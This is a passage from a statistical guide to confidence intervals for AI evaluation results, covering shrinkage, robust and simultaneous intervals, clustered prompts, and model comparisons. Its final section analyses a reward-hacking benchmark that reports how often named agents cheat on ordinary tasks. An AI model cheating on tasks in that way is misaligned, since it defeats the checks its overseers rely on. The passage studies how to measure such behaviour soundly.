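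The reduction from 52% to 13% comes from the other 99 prompts. Most of them never failed, so a prompt with five passes is far more likely to have a failure probability near zero than near 30%. This inference is sound if the prompt is an ordinary draw from the same population and the beta distribution has the right shape.

The short interval can miss the true value when a risky prompt happens to pass every trial. A prompt with a true failure probability of 30% passes all five trials in 17% of studies, and one with a probability of 15% does so in 44%. The short interval misses the true value in both cases, while the exact interval would contain it. If the fitted distribution is right, about two of the 84 clean prompts fail more than 13% of the time, but the data aren't enough to identify them.

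Calculating the 13% limit also meant treating the fitted distribution as known. The 95% interval for the population failure rate extends up to 10.6%. At that rate, with the same intraclass correlation, the limit would be between 17% and 18%. Polson and colleagues explain that ignoring this uncertainty does little harm when the distribution is estimated well from many groups, but can make intervals badly wrong when there are few. They recommend putting a prior on the distribution's parameters so that the final interval includes the uncertainty about them.

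### Coverage for each prompt and coverage on average

The exact interval has *per-item coverage*, which means it contains a prompt's true failure probability in at least 95% of repeated studies, whatever that probability is. *Average coverage* is weaker, requiring only that coverage averages at least 95% across prompts, so 99% coverage for most prompts can make up for 50% for a few.

Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2020), in *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals*, argue that average coverage suits anyone who already shrinks estimates, since shrinkage also makes some units' estimates worse to lower the total error. They also point out that shrinkage can't shorten intervals much if every unit must be guaranteed 95% coverage. For normally distributed estimates, the expected length can be at most 15% below that of the ordinary interval.

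In 1983 Carl Morris described intervals of the average kind, now called *empirical Bayes confidence intervals*. Let s be the standard error of one prompt's average, which is 8.1 percentage points in the running example, and let w be the fraction of its distance from the common value that a prompt keeps after linear shrinkage, here 0.823. The error of the shrunken estimate has two parts:

- noise, with variance w² × s²;
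- bias from shrinkage, with an average square of (1 − w)² × σ_b², where σ_b² is the between-item variance.

With this choice of w, the two parts add up to w × s², so if the true probabilities follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval is the shrunken estimate ± 1.96 × √w × s. Here, that is ±14.4 points, compared with ±15.9 for the ordinary normal interval.

If the true values aren't normally distributed, average coverage can be as low as 74% when shrinkage is almost complete. Every interval then extends about 1.96 times the standard deviation of the true values on either side of the common value, so the intervals miss any true value further away than that. By Chebyshev's inequality, up to 1/1.96², or 26%, of the true values can be that far away.

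### The robust interval

Armstrong and colleagues centre their intervals on the shrunken estimate but don't assume the true values are normally distributed. They can't estimate the bias for a single unit, but they can estimate the average squared bias from the data. They search all bias distributions with that average for the one that makes the intervals miss most often, then widen the intervals until average coverage is 95% even in that case. Their standard version also uses the fourth moment of the true values, which usually makes the intervals a little shorter.

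The table applies their formulas using only the variance. Lengths are relative to the ordinary interval.

| Fraction of distance kept (w) | Length assuming a normal distribution | Its worst average coverage | Length of robust interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 (running example) | 91% | 95% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 93% | 83% |
| 0.3 | 55% | 90% | 81% |
| 0.1 | 32% | 85% | 58% |

In the running example, making the interval robust barely lengthens it, but even the robust interval is only 8% shorter than the ordinary one. The gains are larger when the data on each unit are very noisy. Armstrong and colleagues studied how growing up in each of 595 US areas affects children's later income. Shrinkage left their estimates, on average, less than a tenth of their original distance from the values they were shrunk toward, and the robust 90% intervals were 75% to 88% shorter than the ordinary ones. In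 *Empirical Bayes Double Shrinkage for Combining Biased and Unbiased Causal Estimates* (2023), robust intervals for the effects of a treatment on subgroups were 15% to 50% shorter. Average coverage stayed above 95%, but according to the paper, coverage can be lower for some subgroups.

The beta-binomial limit for a clean prompt falls by three quarters, while the robust interval shrinks by only 8%. The difference comes from assuming a beta distribution, which puts most prompts very close to zero, an assumption the robust method doesn't make.

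Pass-or-fail data with five trials also violate the robust method's assumptions. The method assumes that prompt averages are roughly normal around their true values, and that the spread of true values doesn't depend on a prompt's standard error. With pass-or-fail outcomes, however, the standard error depends directly on the failure probability. The standard version estimates a separate standard error for each prompt. If a prompt has no failures, its estimated standard error is zero, so the method doesn't shrink its failure rate at all and reports an interval from 0% to 0%.

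Armstrong and colleagues tested the method on simulated panels with 100 to 500 units and at least ten observations per unit. With ten observations and normal errors, average coverage was at least 91.8% in all 24 combinations of true distribution and noise level. With skewed errors, the lowest average coverage was 87.8%. The intervals that assume normally distributed true values did worse, with coverage below 80% in some settings. None of these simulations used pass-or-fail outcomes or as few as five observations per unit.

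An analyst could avoid the zero-width intervals by using the common standard error of 8.1 points for every prompt. The robust interval is then the shrunken estimate ±14.6 points. If the true probabilities follow the fitted beta distribution, average coverage is about 93%, but it is 98% for prompts with no observed failures and only about 63% for those with at least one. For a prompt that fails half the time, the interval contains 50% only when exactly three of the five trials fail, which happens in 31% of studies.

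Adding a category such as "cyberattack" as a covariate gives the intended average coverage within each category, if the method's other assumptions hold. It doesn't guarantee that coverage for a prompt that is unusual for its category, because coverage falls as a prompt's true value gets farther from its predicted value, and that distance is unknown.

### Intervals around Lasso estimates

The Lasso sets small item effects to exactly zero, which makes intervals for single prompts harder still. Pötscher and Leeb (2007), in *On the Distribution of Penalized Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, work out its exact behaviour for normally distributed data. Take a standard error of 8.1 points and the Lasso threshold of 10 points used earlier, and treat the common value as known. The probability that the Lasso sets an effect to zero is then:

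- 78% if the true effect is zero;
- 49% if the true effect is 10 points;
- 11% if the true effect is 20 points.

The estimate's distribution therefore has a spike at zero whose size depends on the unknown true effect. A bootstrap has to reproduce this distribution, but five trials are too few to identify it. Even the best rule for deciding whether the true effect is zero or 10 points would be wrong 27% of the time, so any estimate of the distribution that is accurate for one of these effects will often be inaccurate for the other.

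With more trials, an analyst could easily distinguish 0 from 10 points, but the same problem would arise for 0 and some smaller effect. This is why no method can estimate the distribution uniformly well, as Pötscher and Leeb prove. The number of trials a method needs depends on the unknown effect that the analyst is trying to estimate.

One response is to assume that no true effects lie in the awkward region near zero. Pötscher and Leeb object that this would exclude effects large enough for a suitable procedure to detect almost every time. Their objection applies to two relatives of the Lasso when tuned to find the exact set of nonzero effects. The assumption would be particularly hard to defend for safety prompts, because many seem to have small but nonzero failure probabilities.

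The wild bootstrap gives intervals that are too narrow on the running data. This example keeps the Lasso's common value at 1.9% and draws a separate Rademacher weight for each trial. A prompt with no failures has a fitted value of 1.9% and five residuals of −0.019. The random signs can move its average by at most 1.9 points from the fitted value. That is far below the 10-point threshold, so the Lasso sets the effect to zero in every bootstrap data set, and the interval for the effect has zero width. A prompt with one failure has a fitted value of 10%, and its percentile interval runs from −6% to 26%, while the exact interval runs from 0.5% to 72%.

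With five trials, a prompt with a true failure probability of 30% fails at most once in 53% of studies, and both of these bootstrap intervals then miss the 30%. The cutoff that makes the bootstrap valid for the Lasso in large samples doesn't help here, because with so few trials it is about as large as the noise.

Pötscher and Schneider (2008), in *Confidence Sets Based on Penalized Maximum Likelihood Estimators in Gaussian Regression*, calculated how wide an interval centred on the Lasso estimate has to be to cover every possible effect. Measure the half-width a and the threshold η in standard errors, and write Φ(x) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The lowest coverage over all true effects is

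Φ(a − η) − Φ(−a − η).

In the running example, η is 10/8.1, or 1.23. The usual half-width of 1.96 standard errors then gives only 77% coverage in the worst case. Reaching 95% requires 2.88 standard errors, or 23.4 points instead of 15.9, which makes the Lasso interval almost 50% longer than the ordinary one. *Confidence Sets Based on Thresholding Estimators in High-Dimensional Gaussian Regression Models* (Schneider, 2013) shows that these intervals are also always longer than ordinary ones when the number of effects grows with the sample, as it does when each new prompt adds an effect.

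Average coverage would hide the shortfall for large effects. With the half-width of 1.96 standard errors, coverage is 99.9% for effects smaller than 15.9 points and 77% for all larger ones. If nine prompts in ten had small effects, average coverage would be about 98%. Wang and colleagues report a similar imbalance for their bootstrap with the adaptive Lasso, where nominal 95% intervals covered truly zero coefficients almost every time.

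The Lasso can even shorten intervals under the average criterion. Armstrong and colleagues built robust intervals that always contain the Lasso estimate. These intervals were at least 49% shorter than the ordinary ones when the true effects followed a Laplace distribution, which suits the Lasso, and had a variance at most a fifth of the noise variance.

### What five trials reveal about the distribution of failure probabilities

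Since empirical Bayes intervals depend on the distribution of failure probabilities across prompts, it matters how well an evaluator can learn that distribution. The chance of seeing k failures in T trials is the average over prompts of

C(T, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(T − k),

where C(T, k) counts the ways to choose which k trials fail. Multiplied out, this contains no power of p above T. The counts therefore depend on the distribution only through the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^T, its first T *moments*. Two distributions with the same first five moments produce the same counts in five trials, however many prompts the evaluator runs.

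Here are two such sets of 100 prompts:

| Set A | Set B |
|---|---|
| 75 never fail | 70 never fail |
| 10 fail 25% of the time | 10 fail 6.7% of the time |
| 10 fail 75% of the time | 10 fail 50% of the time |
| 5 always fail | 10 fail 93.3% of the time |

Both sets have a failure rate of 15%, and both give the same expected counts:

| Failures in 5 trials | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
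| Expected prompts, either set | 77.4 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 7.4 |

Yet 5% of the prompts in set A fail more than 90% of the time, compared with 10% in set B. Intervals for single prompts differ too. Among prompts that pass all five trials, about 3% in set A fail a quarter of the time, so the 97.5% upper limit on such a prompt's failure rate is 25%, compared with 6.7% in set B. We can't tell from five trials which limit is right. Even a sixth trial would hardly help, since the expected number of prompts that fail all six is 6.78 in set A and 6.75 in set B.

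Theoretical results on this problem measure error by the *earth mover's distance*, the average distance probabilities have to move to turn one distribution into the other. A histogram of raw prompt averages has an error of order 1/√T because the noise in each average is that large. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017) reduced the error to order 1/T by estimating the first T moments and finding a distribution that fits them. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (Vinayak, Kong and colleagues, 2019) proved that maximum likelihood also achieves 1/T, and that no method can improve on this order, when N is large enough and T is below a constant times log N.

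An advantage of these methods is that they don't assume a beta distribution or any other particular shape. But with five trials, 1/T is 0.2, which still has to be multiplied by an unspecified constant, and adding prompts can't reduce the error below the limit set by T. Two sets of prompts can also be a small distance apart and have very different shares above a threshold. Sets A and B are 0.05 apart, but one has twice as many prompts above 90% as the other. An interval for such a share therefore needs more trials per prompt or an assumption about the distribution's shape.

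### How well do beta mixtures fill the gap?

Tironi and colleagues make the second choice, assuming that the distribution is a mixture of one to four beta distributions. They choose the number of components using the Bayesian information criterion, adding one only if it improves the fit enough to justify three more parameters.

Their 104 combinations of model and benchmark came from three collections. Trace and Math have 30 to 53 competition problems per benchmark, and GPQA has 3,600 science questions. The table shows the average error, in percentage points, when predicting 60 attempts from five trials. The reference values are estimates from all 80 recorded trials.

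| Predicted summary | Method | Trace | Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one success | Raw averages | 12.3 | 8.8 | 17.9 |
| At least one success | Beta mixture | 4.6 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| Success every time | Raw averages | 17.0 | 23.4 | 14.5 |
| Success every time | Beta mixture | 5.8 | 9.9 | 1.8 |

If we count failures instead of successes, the last two rows show the share of prompts that fail almost every time. In a safety test, an error of 9.9 points in that share would be very large. The errors on GPQA are much smaller, probably largely because it has 3,600 questions, though its questions and models also differ from those in the other collections.

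Most of this improvement didn't require a mixture. The criterion chose a single beta distribution in 95% of all fits, and in every GPQA fit with five trials. The study is therefore largely a test of the ordinary beta-binomial model, and the results favour that model. Mixtures are rarely chosen because the number of trials limits how many moments can be estimated. A mixture of H beta distributions has 3H − 1 parameters, so five trials, which give only five moments, can identify at most two components. With 35 or more trials, 75% of the GPQA fits used at least two components. A single beta distribution was therefore probably too simple for those questions, but five trials were too few to show this.

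The mixtures also lost their advantage with more data. Once there were about 40 trials per problem, raw averages were better on average at predicting one of the 60-attempt summaries. But to bring the average error down to 3 points, the median combination needed 15 trials per problem with the mixture and 35 with raw averages.

The study provides less evidence about intervals. All 60 nominal 95% intervals, from 20 models on a 30-problem contest, contained the 80-trial estimate, but they were 25 to 30 points wide. The intervals allow for a new draw of problems, while the 80-trial estimates use the same 30 problems, so the intervals should contain the estimates more than 95% of the time. The 60 intervals also share much of their data, because each model supplied three of them and all models faced the same problems.

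Another experiment estimated the whole distribution of accuracy across 100 wordings of an instruction, using about three answers per wording. The estimate was 3.7 points from the true distribution in earth mover's distance, compared with 8.5 for a standard model given the same answers. An average distance doesn't show whether the estimates for the worst few wordings were accurate, and the study included no safety benchmarks.

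### One unsafe model among many

The same reasoning applies when the units are models instead of prompts. Suppose 19 models fail 2% of the time and one fails 12% of the time, and each has 50 independent trials. The average failure rate is 2.5%. The variance between models is about equal to the noise variance, so linear shrinkage moves each model's estimate about halfway to the average.

If we assume the average and the variances are known, shrinkage halves the total squared error over the 20 models. But the unsafe model's estimate averages 7.2% instead of the true 12%, and its squared error rises by about a third. Morris's interval for that model contains the true rate in only about 25% of studies. Coverage is 98% for each safe model, so average coverage is still 94.5%.

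The robust interval is wider and raises average coverage to about 96%. The unsafe model's coverage remains about 25%, because the extra width isn't enough to change which failure counts give an interval that contains 12%. This is consistent with the method's guarantee, which applies only to average coverage, so 19 well-covered models can make up for one that is almost always missed. To decide whether to release that one model, the evaluator should use the model's own failure rate and an interval with per-item coverage rather than rely on average coverage.

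### Choosing the worst prompt or model

An interval that is valid for a single prompt or model can stop being valid if the evaluator picks that prompt or model after seeing the results. Suppose each of 20 models has a true failure rate of 2%. With 50 trials per model, the highest observed failure rate is at least 6% in 80% of studies. In 30% of studies, the exact 95% interval for the model with that rate lies entirely above 2%, because the evaluator has picked the model with the worst luck.

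*Simultaneous intervals* solve this problem because, in at least 95% of studies, every interval contains its true value. They therefore remain valid for whichever unit looks worst. The simplest way to construct them, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the permitted 5% error rate equally among the units. With 20 models, each interval may miss its true value in at most 0.25% of studies. In the example, this lowers the chance that any of the 20 intervals lies above 2% to about 1%.

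With 100 prompts and five trials each, simultaneous intervals are valid but very wide. The interval runs from 0% to 81% for a prompt with no failures, and from 19% to 100% for one that failed all five trials. The evaluator can still conclude that the two prompts that failed every trial have failure rates of at least 19%. Shrinkage can't shorten these intervals much, according to a result that Armstrong and colleagues cite.

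More trials narrow the interval quickly. If a prompt never fails, about 35 trials bring the upper limit on its failure rate down to 10%. For this limit to hold simultaneously for 100 prompts, each needs about 79 trials, so keeping the limit valid when the worst prompt is picked afterward takes roughly twice as many trials.

Armstrong and colleagues also adapt their robust intervals to selected units, such as all prompts whose observed rate exceeds some value. They recompute the width using only the selected range of results. This restores average coverage among the selected prompts but doesn't guarantee coverage for the worst one.

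An approach that needs fewer trials is to use the first five only to choose prompts, and then estimate their failure probabilities from new trials. In the running example, the evaluator could run the 16 prompts that failed at least once another 50 times each. The new trials played no part in the choice, so exact intervals computed from them are valid, and correcting for 16 prompts is enough when claiming which of the 16 is worst. The 84 prompts that never failed would still have only five trials each. Any of them could be worse than the 16, so the evaluator would need to retest them too before naming the worst prompt in the whole set.

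## What if the prompts come from few sources, or only a few models are compared?

If prompts share templates or scenarios, the number of sources can limit the precision of a population interval more than the number of prompts does. With five sources or fewer, a wild cluster bootstrap test with random signs can't give a bounded 95% interval. An analyst can instead get the missing variance information from earlier evaluations, which has worked well for simple rates. Comparing models on the same prompts removes much of the noise, but a few models provide little evidence about models in general.

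### Prompts that share a template or scenario

The population interval in the running example treats the 100 prompts as independent draws. But benchmark builders often write one template and fill in different names, targets or wordings. If a model fails on one version, it will probably fail on the others, so ten versions of one template provide less evidence about other templates than ten unrelated prompts do.

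Suppose the 100 prompts came from five scenarios with 20 prompts each. The cyberattack scenario has a failure rate of 26%, and the other four have 2% each, so the overall rate is still 6.8%. To generalize to other scenarios of this kind, we have only five data points instead of 100. Their spread gives a standard error of 4.8 percentage points, compared with 1.93 for independent prompts. The usual multiplier of 1.96 is also too small for five data points, so we use 2.78 from Student's t distribution. The interval becomes 6.8% ± 13.3 points, which is too wide to tell us much about how the model would do on other scenarios.

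In *Beyond Detection*, Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026) tested whether five models would protect users from rental scams in 300 conversations, built as 15 versions of each of 20 scenario families. They computed intervals by resampling whole families. Llama 3.1-8B gave protective advice in 24.2% of the 240 scam conversations, with an interval from 13.3% to 37.1%. Treating the conversations as independent would give an interval from 18.8% to 29.6%, less than half as wide.

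For GPT-4.1-mini, which gave protective advice in 50.0% of conversations, the family interval was slightly narrower than the interval that treats conversations as independent. Every family contains the same mixture of scam types, and this model's advice probably depended more on the type than on the family. An analyst therefore has to measure the effect of shared sources separately for each model.

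Qwen2.5-7B never gave protective advice, so its interval ran from 0% to 0%. But the data are consistent with a rate as high as 1.2% if the 240 conversations are independent, or 14% if conversations in the same family always have the same result.

### Why random signs need at least six sources

The wild cluster bootstrap has to draw one weight per source to reproduce the differences between sources. In the example, all 100 trials of a scenario then share one random sign. Five scenarios allow only 2⁵ = 32 sign patterns, which produce nine different failure rates.

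The most accurate version of the method tests one candidate rate at a time. To test a rate of 1%, the analyst measures each scenario's distance from 1%, flips the signs of these distances in every possible way, and counts how often the result is at least as extreme as in the real data. The pattern with no flips is the real data, and the pattern with every sign flipped is its mirror image. Both always count, so with G sources the two-sided p-value can't be smaller than

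2 / 2^G = 2^(1 − G).

| Sources | Sign patterns | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.002 |

The 95% interval contains every rate that the test doesn't reject at the 5% level. With five or fewer sources, the test can't reject anything, so the interval for a failure rate is 0% to 100%. If software counts only patterns strictly more extreme than the data, the p-value can be zero, which can hide this problem.

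With six sources of equal size, the test rejects a rate only if all six source averages lie on the same side of it. The 95% interval therefore runs from the lowest source average to the highest. The interval is valid if source averages are distributed symmetrically around the true rate, but rare failures usually break that symmetry. Suppose a model fails half the time on prompts from one source in ten and never on prompts from the others, so the true rate is 5%. In 53% of studies, six randomly chosen sources will include none with failures, so the interval will be 0% to 0%.

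The percentile interval is always bounded but can still be unreliable. For the five scenarios, it runs from −0.9% to 14.5%, far narrower than the t interval.

### Richer weights and large sources

The economist Matthew Webb proposed weights with six possible values instead of two: ±√(1/2), ±1 and ±√(3/2), each with probability 1/6. They have mean 0 and variance 1, as the method requires. With five sources, there are 6⁵ = 7,776 possible patterns of weights. In the five-scenario example, the p-value for a true rate of 1% falls from 0.063 to 0.030, so the test rejects that rate at the 5% level.

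But the additional patterns don't add information about the sources. If source averages are symmetric around the true rate, all five fall on the same side of it in 6.3% of studies, whatever weights the analyst draws. Webb's weights make the p-value less coarse, but the exact symmetry argument that justifies random signs doesn't apply to them.

The 2021 paper by Canay, Santos and Shaikh gives conditions under which random signs work with a few large clusters. The number of clusters stays fixed while the number of observations in each one grows. The clusters must be independent of each other, and dependence within each cluster must be weak enough for the central limit theorem to apply. Covariates must have a similar structure in every cluster, and the analyst must impose the hypothesis when rebuilding the data. In the limit, a test that doesn't divide by a standard error then rejects a true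 hypothesis at most 5% of the time. The rejection rate of a studentized test, which does divide by one, can exceed 5% by at most 2^(1 − G), where G is the number of clusters. This is 3.1 percentage points for six clusters and 0.2 for ten.

A plain failure rate easily meets the condition on covariates because it has no covariates that vary. The condition on dependence is harder to meet. If all prompts from one template tend to fail together, adding prompts brings the template's average closer to that template's own rate, not to the overall rate. The large-cluster argument then doesn't apply, and the analyst must again assume that source averages are symmetric. That assumption is more plausible for differences between two similar models, since swapping the models' names reverses the sign of every difference.

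### Borrowing variance from earlier evaluations

Qiu tested another solution, estimating the variation between sources from data outside the evaluation. The first test used GSM-Symbolic, the collection of mathematics templates mentioned earlier. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems, varying the number of templates they came from. Qiu treated a small model's score on the whole pool of problems as the true score and counted how often nominal 95% intervals contained it.

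| Templates × problems per template | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage, independent problems assumed | Coverage, template bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 points | 51% | 85% |

The interval that ignores templates is hardly wider with ten templates than with 100, although the score varies more than three times as much with ten. Resampling whole templates helps but doesn't solve the problem. The ten templates were spread over three difficulty levels, which left only three or four per level to resample.

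Qiu also drew 40 tasks at a time from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 code repositories. A bootstrap over repositories had coverage of 91% with eight repositories, 82% with four, 53% with two and 0% with one. With a single repository, every resample contains the same tasks, so the interval has zero width. Ignoring the repositories gave 83% coverage with one repository.

Qiu borrowed the variance from separate pilot data by estimating the intraclass correlation (rho) between sources. For GSM-Symbolic, the pilot used templates derived from 15 other questions, and rho was 0.74. With ten problems per template, the design effect widens the ordinary interval by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.74), or about 2.8. On the concentrated designs, this adjustment brought coverage to 93–98% on GSM-Symbolic and 94–95% on SWE-bench, even with one repository.

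The same correction failed for *pass@16*, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. Coverage was only 85% with 20 templates and 76% with ten. The pilot estimates of rho for this score ranged from 0.00 to 0.61 across splits of the data, so they were probably too noisy. Qiu also suggests that the formula may omit features of the sampling design that matter more for pass@16. Safety benchmarks that report whether a prompt fails at least once in several attempts use the same kind of score, so the correction may not work for them either.

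The pilot and test data must not share sources. GSM-Symbolic contains easier and harder versions of the same questions, and Qiu's first split put versions of the same question in both the pilot and the test data. This overlap inflated the measured coverage of the pass@16 correction from 76% to 80% for ten templates. A safety evaluator who builds several attacks from one original prompt should therefore keep all of them in either the pilot or the test data.

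A large rho doesn't always come from shared sources. Qiu grouped MATH-500 problems by subject and difficulty and found a rho of 0.40, but ordinary intervals had 99% coverage once every draw contained the same mix of subjects and difficulties. An evaluator should fix the mix of categories before measuring how much the sources within them differ.

An older model's rho may also be wrong for a new one. Among 129 systems tested on SWE-bench, 90% had a rho between 0.007 and 0.073. With 20 tasks from each repository, those two values widen an interval by factors of 1.06 and 1.55. Results from only three earlier systems were enough to plan for a typical new system, but not for every new system.

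Borrowing a variance changes only the width of the interval, while shrinking the source effects would change the estimates for individual scenarios. In the five-scenario example, a borrowed rho of 0.10 gives an interval of 6.8% ± 6.4 points, and a rho of 0.25 gives 6.8% ± 9.1 points, so a wrong rho doesn't affect the estimate itself. Shrinkage would pull the cyberattack scenario's 26% toward the others. It also can't be used to estimate how much new scenarios would differ, because all its information comes from the same five.

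### What cancels when models run the same prompts

In a crossed design, a prompt's general difficulty cancels from the difference between two models. Adding models to the earlier regression shows what remains:

y_imt = μ + α_i + β_m + γ_im + e_imt.

Here β_m is the effect of model m, and γ_im is the *interaction*, or how unusually hard prompt i is for model m in particular. Subtracting one model's average from another's on the same prompt leaves the difference between their model effects, the difference between their interactions, and the trial noise.

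Pairing can greatly reduce the number of prompts needed to detect a gap between models. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examined 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard. Detecting a gap of the observed size took a median of 2.15 times as many prompts with a formula for separate samples as with paired differences.

Pairing doesn't remove a model's advantage on a whole group of prompts. Kotawala also compared neighbouring models in the top ten of MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions. The test was too small to reliably detect four of the nine gaps when questions were treated as independent, and six when the 14 subjects were treated as sources. If one model is better at chemistry and another at law, more chemistry questions won't show which is better across new subjects. An analyst should therefore resample the paired differences by source, as Xu and colleagues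 did with their scenario families.

### What a few models show about models in general

Some claims go beyond the named models, for example that current models fail 7% of prompts of some kind. The prompts and the models are then both samples. With M models, the variance of the overall average is

σ_m²/M + σ_b²/N + σ_x²/(M × N) + σ_w²/(M × N × T),

where σ_m² is the variance between models, σ_x² is the variance of the interactions, and σ_b² and σ_w² are the between-item and within-item variances as before.

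Resampling prompts, with all models' results attached, misses the first term because every resample contains the same models, and resampling only models misses the second because the prompts stay the same. An analyst can resample both independently, but this counts the last two terms about three times. The excess is small only when differences between models and between prompts dominate.

No resampling scheme can make up for having very few models. Suppose three models have failure rates of 2%, 7% and 12%. A resample of three has a 1/27 (3.7%) chance of containing only the 2% model, and the same chance of containing only the 12% model. Both chances exceed 2.5%, so the 95% percentile interval runs from 2% to 12%. But even if the models were random draws from a symmetric distribution, the range from the lowest to the highest of three draws would contain the distribution's centre only 75% of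 the time. A 95% t interval would be 7% ± 12.4 percentage points.

Models aren't random draws either. Models from one company often share training data and methods, so the company is a source, just as a template is. The population of models also changes with each release. An evaluator who compares only a few models can support claims about those models, but can conclude little about models in general.

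### How results vary on agent leaderboards

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) measured several of these variances for AI agents in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*. Their main data set contains 29,923 attempts by 54 models at tasks from nine benchmarks. The models ran in 13 *scaffolds*, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions. They fitted a mixed model for the log odds of success. Squaring its estimated standard deviations gives the approximate shares below.

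| Source of variation | Share of variance | Cancels between models with the same tasks and scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 31% | Yes |
| Task within a benchmark | 30% | Yes |
| Scaffold, overall and by benchmark | 6% | Yes |
| Task and scaffold together | 5% | Yes |
| Model | 3% | No, this is the difference of interest |
| Task and model together | 4% | No |
| Model with benchmark or scaffold | 4% | No |
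| Remainder, including runs | 17% | No |

About 72% of the variance therefore cancels in a fair comparison. Few combinations had repeated runs, so the table doesn't show how much results vary from run to run. The remainder mixes this variation with peculiarities of single combinations, and the logistic model sets the remainder's size by convention.

More tasks help only up to a point. Hardy and colleagues define the reliability of a ranking as the share of variance in measured differences that comes from lasting differences between models. Using their pooled estimates, unlimited tasks from one benchmark in one scaffold would give

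0.608 / (0.608 + 0.270 + 0.130 + 0.303) = 0.46.

The numerator is the variance between models. The other terms reflect how well a particular model suits the benchmark, the scaffold and the combination of the two. Adding tasks doesn't shrink any of these terms, but spreading the tasks over nine benchmarks raises the limit to 0.76.

When Hardy and colleagues analysed each benchmark separately, reliability for ranking the underlying models ranged from 0.148 to 0.841, and unlimited tasks would have raised it by at most 0.097. Reliability for ranking fixed combinations of model and scaffold ranged from 0.935 to 0.994. An evaluator can therefore draw much firmer conclusions about the tested agent than about the same model in a different scaffold. The estimates for scaffolds are uncertain because most benchmarks used only two or three, and the benchmarks tested ability rather than safety.

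### Cheating rates from 25 scenarios

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, illustrates these limits in a current safety comparison. Its reward-hacking benchmark measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a score of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

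Faisal reports that the 25 scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. If every scenario had exactly five runs, every score would be a multiple of 0.8%. The 4.1% score and GPT-6.2 Sol's 1.1% are not, so some scenarios must have had a different number of runs, probably because they had several variants.

A model's score is the average of its cheating rates in 25 scenarios, so a scenario in which it always cheats adds 4 points. The 25 rates sum to 20% for Astra, about 102% for Fable and 200% for Neon. Astra therefore cheated in at most about a fifth of the runs of any scenario. Fable may have cheated every time in one scenario and almost never elsewhere, or about a tenth of the time in ten scenarios. The standard error for the population of scenarios would be 4.0 points in the first case and 1.0 in the second.

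Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%. If Gray Swan resampled scenarios, an interval that wide would be consistent with a model that cheated in about a fifth of the runs in each of five scenarios. It would also be consistent with about 140 independent runs, so we can't tell from the width alone which uncertainty the interval measures.

Comparing two models requires their results for each scenario. In a sign-flip test, only scenarios on which the models differ add sign patterns, because flipping the sign of a zero difference changes nothing. If Astra and Fable differ on fewer than six, a two-sided test can't give a p-value below 0.05. Their gap of 3.3 points could come from a single scenario, and the gap of 7.2 points between Astra and Neon could come from two. The scores alone therefore don't establish that Astra would cheat less than either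 model on new scenarios.

The comparison with the lowest-ranked model is much clearer. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8%, so it must have cheated more often than Astra in at least 14 scenarios.

Within the fixed set of 25 scenarios, even one scenario can be enough to show that two models differ. If one model cheats in all five runs of a scenario and another cheats in none, the exact two-sided p-value for equal cheating rates in that scenario is 0.008. An analyst who picks the scenario after seeing the results would still have to correct for that choice.

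Scenarios in the same environment may also share weaknesses that an agent can exploit, in which case the environment should count as the source. A paired test across eleven environments can give p-values as low as 0.001, so it is usable if the models differ in enough of them. According to Faisal, Gray Swan publishes its results by model and environment, so other researchers could run this test.
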